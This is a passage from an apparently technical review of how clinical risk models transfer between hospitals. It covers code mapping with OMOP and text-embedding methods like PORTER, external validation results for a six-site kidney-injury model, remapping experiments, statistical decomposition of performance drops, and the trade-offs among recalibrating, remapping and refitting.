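The labels still needed a shared definition. To label a patient with kidney injury, someone had to find creatinine in each database and get its unit right. Reading inputs as text removes much of the mapping work, but a mistake in the variables that define the label would do as much harm as before.

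### The same patients under different names

A cleaner test is to describe the same events from one hospital in two ways. In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from SickKids, a children's hospital, using OMOP's names for events, then gave it the same patients' records with the hospital's own names. The two versions shared only two event descriptions. The labels stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the names.

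PORTER converts each event's name into an embedding with a text model that stays fixed during training. It handles numbers separately. If a normal range is available, PORTER calculates where the result falls within it:

position = (value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Expressing a lab result as its position relative to the normal range, with 0 at the lower limit and 1 at the upper, removes most unit problems. A creatinine of 124 µmol/L with a normal range of 60 to 110 has a position of 1.28. In mg/dL, the same result is 1.40 with a range of 0.68 to 1.24, which gives about the same position. When the range is missing, PORTER uses the logarithm of the value, so unit mix-ups matter again. PCORnet's checks no longer test whether sites supply normal ranges.

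The mean AUROCs over 74 prediction tasks were:

| Model | Event names used in training | Event names used in testing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTER | OMOP | OMOP | 0.884 |
| PORTER | OMOP | Hospital's own | 0.848 |
| PORTER with random embeddings | OMOP | Hospital's own | 0.780 |
| Fixed vocabulary | OMOP | OMOP | 0.884 |
| Fixed vocabulary | Hospital's own | Hospital's own | 0.873 |

Without any mapping, PORTER reached 0.848, compared with 0.873 for a model trained on the hospital's own names. Replacing PORTER's text embeddings with random ones lowered its score to 0.780.

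The last two rows also show the benefit of mapping within one hospital. The two fixed-vocabulary models used the same patients, labels and design, and the one trained on OMOP's names scored 0.011 higher. OMOP reduces the hospital's 105,551 concepts to 15,516, so each concept appears more often in the training data. The result comes from one hospital, and Guo and colleagues included the 0.873 model only as a reference for PORTER, but researchers rarely compare models that differ only in names and codes.

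The team then moved the models to MIMIC. PORTER scored 0.823, compared with 0.810 for the fixed-vocabulary model, which had to drop 69% of MIMIC's events. The fixed-vocabulary model still scored nearly as well as PORTER, perhaps because the remaining events included common laboratory tests. A model trained on MIMIC itself scored 0.848. PORTER with random embeddings scored 0.812 on MIMIC, so using the names added only about 0.011.

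A simpler text method writes out the whole record and gives it to a general language model. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025), a preprint that Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) later published in a journal, found that this method matched CLMBR on 15 tasks at Stanford. It did better than CLMBR on some tasks in the UK Biobank, which the preprint attributes partly to covering more of the codes. At SickKids, however, PORTER beat a similar text method on 69 of 74 tasks. PORTER also used 329 times less computing, because it processes each name once instead of rereading every patient's record for every task.

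### Is expert mapping still necessary?

Researchers disagree about whether multi-site models require expert mapping or can largely avoid that expense by using text. Nicora and colleagues credit OMOP and related standards with making the Stanford model usable in Italy, and Burkhart and colleagues found CLIF essential to their design. Hur and colleagues present text as a practical alternative to common data models, which may be too expensive for smaller hospitals.

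Part of the dispute is how much accuracy a team will give up to avoid the mapping work. At SickKids, PORTER's AUROC was 0.036 lower with unmapped names than with the OMOP names it was trained on. A hospital that would otherwise have no model might accept that loss, especially if it plans to adapt the model with local data. A network that already has a good OMOP conversion has less reason to.

PORTER depends on descriptions that a text model can interpret, and local names are not always clear. "Creatinine, plasma" is easy, but a text model may treat "CREAT U" as another name for the blood test, though it means urine creatinine. Expert mapping can resolve such cases once for everyone. Text models have an advantage with rare codes that experts never map, since even a rough description provides some information.

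Text models still need mapping outside their inputs, because the same codes also define the cohort, the label and the groups in a subgroup audit. An error in any of these affects a text model too. A team with limited time could therefore have experts map the variables behind the label and the audit, along with the most important predictors, and give the model the rest as text.

A direct test would train the same model design twice on the same patient stays, once with expert mapping and once without, and then evaluate both versions at another hospital. MIMIC-IV is available to researchers in both its original form and CLIF, so the training would need no new data.

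## Testing a model at a new site and finding the cause of a drop

Most hospitals that use a risk model supplied none of its training data, so they need to know how well it works on their own patients. Researchers seldom test this. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that only 84 of 572 intensive-care studies had tested their models on outside data, and 67 of those 84 used the MIMIC database. Accuracy usually falls in such tests. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of intensive-care models, reports that AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 at external sites. A drop of that size could occur because the new hospital has different patients, its doctors work differently, or its ETL has mapped something wrongly, and each cause needs a different remedy.

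### Comparing a transported model with a refitted one

The hospital first applies the model exactly as its developers trained it, with the original code lists, unit conversions and rules for filling in missing values (the transported model). It selects patients and labels outcomes by the original definitions. It then trains the same kind of model on its own records (the refitted model) and tests both on the same held-out patients, ideally people admitted after those in the training data.

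The refitted model is needed because some groups of patients are harder to rank than others, which makes the AUROC at the original site a poor benchmark. If a hospital admits only very sick people, their risks are all similar and even a good model will rank them badly. The refitted model's AUROC shows roughly how well a model can do with the local records, although at a small hospital it may be lower than the transported model's because the refitted model had few cases to learn from.

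The hospital then compares the two models' discrimination, calibration and performance in subgroups.

| Result at the new hospital | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both models rank patients poorly | The patients are harder to tell apart, or the records lack something that both models need |
| The refitted model ranks much better | Some inputs have different codes or a different meaning here |
| Both rank well, but the transported model's risks are all too high or too low | The outcome is rarer or more common here |
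| The transported model fails in one group only | The hospital records that group differently, or the training data had few such patients |

These patterns narrow the search for the cause but do not identify it. *Beyond AUC*, a 2026 guide for cancer doctors, recommends comparing the two sites' case mix, measurement, treatment, outcome definitions and missing data after a drop. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, begin their guide to external validation with the quality of the dataset. Checking the data first makes sense for converted records, because a hospital that runs the between-site checks from the section on documentation may find an empty input before it tests the model.

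### Six health systems and one kidney-injury model

The 2020 kidney-injury study by Song and colleagues is a well-documented example of testing a model at a new site. Some newer generative models lose less accuracy when moved between sites, but the mapping problems the study found still occur.

The team studied adults who spent at least two days in hospital and had at least two creatinine results. Each day, a gradient boosting model estimated their risk of kidney injury within the next 48 hours. The training data came from Site 1, which had 153,821 admissions and 38,920 variables. Only 1,933 of those variables (5%) existed at all six sites, although every site used PCORnet's common data model.

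*Systematic review of externally validated machine learning models* (Wainstein, Flanagan and colleagues, 2023) lists the transported model's AUROC at each site. The Site 1 figures come from patients admitted after the training period.

| Site | Any kidney injury | Moderate-to-severe injury | Drop from Site 1, moderate-to-severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.81 | |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
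| 4 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

At Site 5, comparing the transported model only with its own score at Site 1 would have understated its shortfall. Its AUROC for any kidney injury was 0.71, only 0.05 lower than at Site 1, but a model refitted on Site 5's own records scored 0.83, which was 0.12 higher. Refitted models also did better at predicting any injury 24 hours ahead, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.89 across the sites, compared with 0.66 to 0.81 for the transported model.

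Calibration was less useful for detecting the drop. For the most severe injuries, refitting did not significantly improve calibration at three of the five sites. A hospital that checked only whether the predicted risks were right on average could have kept a model that ranked its patients much worse than a local model would.

Song and colleagues repeated the whole training procedure at each site, so the refitted models had new weights and could also use local codes that were absent from the transported model's training data. The gain from refitting therefore combines the effects of new weights and local codes, and the study does not separate them.

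Wainstein and colleagues screened 889 studies and found only two others that met their criteria. Those two models, with 59 and 107 inputs, kept AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for moderate-to-severe injury at outside hospitals. These results don't show that models with fewer inputs transfer better, because those studies moved models between hospitals in the same city or state, while the six PCORnet sites spanned several states. The review also gives 1,933 as the number of inputs in the PCORnet model. That cannot be right for the main version, because one of that version's most important inputs existed only at Site 1.

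### The vancomycin code that only one site used

That input was the number of days a patient had received vancomycin. It ranked second among the source model's inputs, and exposure raised the odds of moderate-to-severe injury about 1.8 times. But the model identified the drug by a single RxNorm code for the injectable solution, which none of the other five sites used. They had all given patients vancomycin but recorded it under RxNorm codes at other levels of detail. The transported model therefore had no record of the drug for any patient at those sites.

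Even after refitting, vancomycin was less important at the other sites than at Site 1. Song and colleagues suggest that only the code used at Site 1 gave a signal strong enough for a model to pick up. One possible reason is that the other sites split their vancomycin exposures over several codes, as in the azithromycin example.

Glucose was split differently. Some sites' models relied on serum glucose (LOINC 2345-7) and others on glucose from an automated test strip (2340-8). These are different tests, so both codes can be correct. Merging the results into one input is a clinical decision about whether the two methods agree closely enough, which looking up codes can't settle.

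The team did not rerun the model with vancomycin remapped, so the effect of the missing code on accuracy is unknown. The code was missing at all five outside sites, yet the drop for moderate-to-severe injury ranged from 0.01 at Site 5 to 0.13 at Site 4. Something else must account for most of that difference, unless vancomycin matters far more at some sites than at others.

Song and colleagues are inconsistent about the cause of the loss. In the abstract, they attribute it to risk factors that differ between populations. In the discussion, they also attribute it to differences in vocabulary and documentation, which fits the vancomycin finding better.

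The paper also contradicts itself about haemoglobin. In the results section, higher haemoglobin went with lower risk at Site 1 and higher risk at Site 4, but the discussion reverses these directions. The paper explains the difference between sites by noting that patients with moderate-to-severe injury had higher haemoglobin at Site 4 than at Site 1, which fits the results section. It found no such difference among patients with mild injury. A unit error would have shifted everyone's values, so the haemoglobin difference looks more like a result of differences in patients or care than a conversion error.

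### Predicting the drop from the inputs

Refitting a model at every new hospital is expensive, so Song and colleagues tried to predict the drop without it. Their measure, the adjusted maximum mean discrepancy, compares the distribution of each input at the two sites. For one input, the unadjusted version is:

MMD = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 × average κ(x, y)

Here x and x′ are the values of two different patients at the source site, y and y′ are the values of two patients at the new site, and κ measures how similar two values are. κ is usually a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as the values move apart. The formula adds the typical similarity within the source site to that within the new site, then subtracts twice the typical similarity between the sites. If the sites are alike, the result is about zero.

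A yes-or-no input, such as whether a patient had a drug, shows why the measure needed adjusting. If κ is 1 when both patients had the drug or neither did, and 0 otherwise, the formula simplifies to 2(p − q)², where p and q are the shares of patients on the drug at each site. If 10% of patients had the drug at the source site and the new site has not mapped it, q is 0 and the discrepancy is 2 × 0.1², or 0.02, on a scale that runs to 2. The discrepancy is small even though the drug is entirely missing from the new site's mapped data.

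The adjustment penalises missing variables. When an input is empty at the new site, the team fills it with values that would be very unusual at the source, such as those from the top and bottom 1% of the source distribution, so that it counts as very different. The paper also gives a formula for the fill-in values, but it would not have this effect because it uses the standard error of the mean. With 100,000 admissions, its cut-offs lie within 1% of a standard deviation of the average, where ordinary values are. The team then weights each input by its importance in the source model. As they added inputs in order of importance, the measure jumped at the second, vancomycin, and came down again at the third, body mass index, which every site recorded in a similar way.

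For moderate-to-severe injury, the team fitted a straight line to the results:

AUROC drop = −0.018 + 0.344 × discrepancy

| Discrepancy | Predicted drop | Expected AUROC, starting from 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.018 (a gain) | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.051 | 0.76 |

The paper's own example gives 0.77 for a discrepancy of 0.1, because it leaves out the −0.018.

Song and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the discrepancy and the drop, and conclude that the measure can accurately predict the change at any hospital. The evidence for that is thin because the correlation comes from only five outside sites, which gives it a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to nearly 1. The team also chose to use 13 inputs because that number gave the highest correlation. The correlation was 0.15 with one input and settled at 0.91 with many.

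A further test used each site in turn as the source, with three kinds of model. The correlation was above 0.9 in 16 of the 18 combinations, which is encouraging, but all 18 reuse the same six sites, and each has its own best number of inputs. The line fitted to all of them has a slope of 0.257, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.44. At a discrepancy of 0.2, that range of slopes gives a predicted drop from 0.002 to 0.074, which is too wide for a hospital to tell whether to worry. A convincing test would be to predict the drop at a seventh site before measuring it.

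The measure also uses only the inputs, so it would miss a hospital where haemoglobin has the same distribution but the opposite relationship to kidney injury. It may be most useful for listing which inputs differ, since an input that is very different from the source is a good place to look for a mapping fault.

### Remapping one variable and rerunning the model

The hospital could measure how much the vancomycin code mismatch affects performance by running the transported model twice on the same patients. The first run uses the records as they stand. For the second, the hospital translates its own codes for injected vancomycin into the one the model uses and changes nothing else. Any change in AUROC or calibration comes from the mapping, because the patients, their care and the model's weights are identical.

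Suppose the results at Hospital B are as follows:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Transported model, records as converted | 0.70 |
| Transported model, vancomycin remapped | 0.74 |
| Model refitted on the remapped records | 0.80 |

The mapping explains 0.04 of the 0.10 gap. The other 0.06 comes from different patients, different care or undetected mapping faults. If the hospital remaps several variables, it should test them both individually and together, because two inputs that carry the same information can each look unimportant alone. Creatinine also defines the outcome, so remapping it can change the inputs and the label at once. The hospital should change them separately.

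*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind within one hospital. The team used a logistic regression to predict infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, at University of Michigan Health. They had developed the model on records from a research database, which can take up to a week to receive and process new entries. In live use, the model received its data through a faster, purpose-built feed. After a year, the team extracted the same patients' records from the research database to compare the two routes.

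| Patients | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in the year, and the last two only in the route. AUROC rose slightly with the new year's patients and fell by 0.016 with the live feed, so the data route accounted for the whole decline in AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. Almost all of its worsening, however, came with the new year. The effect of the route on AUROC was not statistically significant, with only 188 infections among 26,864 stays.

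Ötles and colleagues then replaced one group of inputs at a time in the live data with the research database's version. Replacing the patients' medication history raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, by far the largest gain. The live feed had to combine older and newer records to cover the past 90 days of drugs, and the two did not join cleanly. The swaps covered only the first half of the year, but they show how a team can find the faulty input. Counting the inputs that differed would have helped little, because 77% of the 8,070 inputs differed at least once between the live data and the research database.

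Calibration was poor by either route, although the paper calls it fair. Only 0.7% of patients had the infection, so a model that predicted 0.7% for everyone would have a Brier score of about 0.007.

This experiment compared two extraction routes rather than two mappings to a common data model. The closest equivalent for mapping is the PORTER test at SickKids in the previous section, which gave one model the same patients' records under two sets of names.

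Studies that move a model between hospitals usually don't test what caused a drop in performance. *An interpretable machine-learning model for early prediction of acute kidney injury* (2026), on patients with multiple serious injuries, reports an AUROC of 0.709 on eICU, lower than on its MIMIC-IV test patients. The paper lists database structure, case mix, harmonisation of the inputs, clinical practice and the recording of outcomes as possible reasons, but tests none of them. Both databases are public, so another team could remap the inputs and find out how much harmonisation matters.

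The OHDSI community has made external testing more routine, because models built on OMOP data can run on any other OMOP database. *Comparing penalization methods for linear models on large observational health data* describes building models on each of five American databases and testing them on the other four, which gives 20 transfers for each outcome and method. *Development and validation of a patient-level model to predict dementia* also used five OMOP databases, including one from German general practice. Both studies mix insurance claims with EHR data, and these record different things about the same patient, so a drop in performance between two databases could come from differences in the patients or in the records.

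### Splitting a drop into parts

Remapping is practical when there is a suspected cause. Statistical methods can help find one by attributing parts of the drop in performance to different possible sources. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) separates changes in the population from changes in how hospitals select, treat and record patients. Its example of the second kind is the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in cancer, where a more sensitive scan moves patients to a different disease stage although their health has not changed.

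Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, split a change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = effect of demographics + effect of diagnoses, given demographics + effect of outcomes, given both

One method is to replace one part of the original data at a time with the new data, record how accuracy changes, and then estimate how much each variable contributes. In one example, a model that predicted readmission was 70% accurate for a hospital's general patients but 53% accurate for those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from the diagnoses, mainly two linked to drug use and mental health. Clinicians confirmed that over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. Both groups came from the same hospital, so differences in mapping between sites could not have caused the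 drop.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) tested a similar method on a deliberate change to the data. The team altered the mix of ages in data from hospitals in the American Midwest, then moved a model that predicts death in intensive care from those hospitals to hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the worsening in the Brier score to age. When the team corrected the age mix and retrained the model, the drop in performance shrank by 36.6%. Researchers could deliberately unmap a drug to test whether these methods also detect mapping faults.

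There is reason to expect trouble. Take the unmapped drug from the section on missing data (10% of patients receive it, and their risk is 20% instead of 5%). Splitting the change in the Brier score between the two sites gives:

| Step | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First site | 0.0588 | |
| Use the second site's drug records, keep the first site's risks | 0.0475 | −0.0113 |
| Use the second site's outcomes as well | 0.0610 | +0.0135 |

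One missing code produced both changes, and the patients and their care are the same at both sites. The first change looks like a healthier population because nobody appears to be on the drug. The second looks like a change in the disease or its treatment, because 6.5% of apparently untreated patients now have the outcome instead of 5%. An analyst could reasonably but wrongly report that the second site has healthier patients and worse care.

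*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares outcomes only among the kinds of patient that appear in both datasets, which is a sensible way to avoid comparing unlike people. The restriction does not help here because no patient at the second site appears to be on the drug, so the comparison excludes the treated patients at the first site.

Feng and colleagues note that a variable can contribute to a drop because of differences in missing data, in how common a condition is or in how researchers selected the patients. They advise teams to retrain the model if the patients have changed and to fix the data collection if the documentation has changed. Their method identifies which variable to investigate, but someone at the hospital still has to find out why it differs.

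Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that collecting more records of the same kind cannot remove part of this uncertainty. In their example, 30% of patients at one hospital and 70% at another have sepsis. A warning flag catches 90% of the cases and wrongly marks 10% of the other patients. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of those without it. Among flagged patients, mortality is 68% at the first hospital and 77% at the second. Care and biology are identical at the two hospitals, and mortality differs only because a flagged patient at the second is more likely to have sepsis. But the same mortality figures would appear if the flag were perfect and the second hospital's care were worse.

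Outside information can distinguish between the competing explanations. If a separate study showed that the flag was wrong less than about 6% of the time, the difference in patients could not explain the gap. Tests that hospitals perform on everyone can also help if they meet strict conditions, such as two of them making independent errors.

The effect of mapping is easier to isolate than the effects of patients or care, because a hospital can't re-treat past patients the way another hospital would, but it can convert their source records again with a different mapping.

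When records must stay at each site, Shi and colleagues suggest two partial checks in their study of the two Kaiser systems. The first is to weight one site's patients so that their recorded characteristics match the other's on average, which makes coding a more likely reason for any remaining difference. This works only for characteristics that both sites record. Haemoglobin A1c, for example, was missing for 42% of patients in Washington but 5% in Northwest, partly because outside clinics ordered some of the tests. The second is to compare codes that both sites are known to use in the same way. If even those differ, something other than coding is probably involved.

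### Choosing a remedy

A hospital whose transported model does badly has four main options.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | The predicted risks, but hardly the ranking | Some local outcomes | The model ranks patients badly |
| Remap | The inputs | Someone who knows the local codes | The patients or their care differ |
| Refit | The weights, and perhaps the inputs | Many local outcomes | The hospital is small, or its mapping is about to change |
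| Restrict inputs to shared variables | The list of inputs | The original training data, to retrain the model | An important predictor is not shared |

Recalibration suits a model that ranks patients well but gets the overall level of risk wrong. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) describes one such model, which predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its AUROC was 0.708 on its development patients and 0.718 on 100 patients elsewhere, but its predicted risks were too high because the complication was rarer there. The calibration results imply a correction of −1.043 to the model's constant, which multiplies every patient's odds by about 0.35, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes 26%. The size of the correction is uncertain because only 25 of the 100 patients had the complication.

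Recalibration can also hide a mapping fault. In the unmapped-drug example, it would correct the average predicted risk and the model would pass the calibration check, but the treated patients' data would still not show that they had taken the drug.

Remapping should therefore come before the other remedies. Refitting on faulty records can produce good test results, because the model learns to predict without the missing input or to use whatever code the hospital uses. When the hospital later corrects its mapping, the refitted model receives data unlike its training data. Remapping also helps every other study that uses the same tables.

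Refitting is the most thorough remedy, but it can take a lot of work. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (2026) tested a model that detects self-harm in emergency department triage notes. At a second hospital, its AUPRC was 0.78. Its predicted risks were still well calibrated, so recalibration would have helped little. A model trained only on the second hospital's notes reached 0.85, but this required six years of notes, which the team estimated would take 6,320 person-hours to gather.

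*Exploring the limits of localization* (2026) compared single-hospital, pooled and federated models for predicting kidney injury after surgery across 31 hospitals. Federated stacking, which combines the predictions of several models, improved results at individual hospitals.

Restricting a model's inputs avoids some mapping work. The model in *Machine Learning Predicts Cerebral Vasospasm in Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Patients* used only standard, widely available variables when a second centre tested it, but staff there still had to map the predictors by hand and check the dataset several times. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, concludes that short input lists and local recalibration matter more for transfer than a complex model design. It cites a 20-variable model that transferred moderately well to five Chinese hospitals and improved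 when refitted.

In the six-site study, keeping only the variables that all sites share would leave 1,933 variables and drop vancomycin, because the sites had no common code for the injection. Mapping the codes to a broader level first would let the team keep it, so combining restriction with remapping works better than using either alone.

### Four approaches in three emergency departments

Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction across healthcare settings*, compared several of these options. They used 288,962 emergency department visits at two children's hospitals, in Boston and Los Angeles, and at South Shore, a general hospital in Massachusetts. Their XGBoost models predicted whether a patient would be admitted, using data from the first hour of the visit.

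A ready-made model was trained at one hospital and used unchanged at another. A site-specific model was trained only on local data, and a uniform model on data from all three hospitals. The fourth kind of model, called "calibrated", is closer to refitting, because one hospital chose the 20 most useful inputs and another used them to train a new model on its own patients. The table shows the AUROCs, with the hospital that supplied the model or the inputs in brackets.

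| Tested at | Ready-made | "Calibrated" | Uniform | Site-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.62 (Los Angeles), 0.64 (South Shore) | 0.87 (Los Angeles), 0.88 (South Shore) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Los Angeles | 0.85 (Boston), 0.62 (South Shore) | 0.92 (Boston), 0.92 (South Shore) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| South Shore | 0.74 (Boston), 0.65 (Los Angeles) | 0.91 (Boston), 0.91 (Los Angeles) | 0.93 | 0.93 |

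The ready-made models did far worse than the rest. Barak-Corren and colleagues point out that performance dropped less when the Boston model was used at the other children's hospital. But the Los Angeles model scored only 0.62 in Boston, even though both hospitals treat children and use EHR software from the same company.

The "calibrated" models came within 0.03 of the site-specific ones while using only 20 inputs chosen at another hospital. Each hospital's records therefore contained the necessary information, but the relationship between the inputs and admission did not transfer. For a hospital with enough patients to train on, this is a good compromise, because staff match 20 variables instead of thousands.

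The experiment does not show why the relationships differed. Refitting corrects for a unit mismatch as easily as for a difference in medical practice, so a good score after refitting is no evidence that the mapping was sound. Some of the differences certainly came from practice. In the team's earlier work, a calcium test predicted admission at one hospital because doctors ordered it as part of a routine set for the sickest patients. At another, staff measured height almost only in patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder, so a recorded height predicted admission. Even if both hospitals mapped calcium and height perfectly, a model that had learned either pattern would mislead doctors at a hospital that tests and measures everyone.
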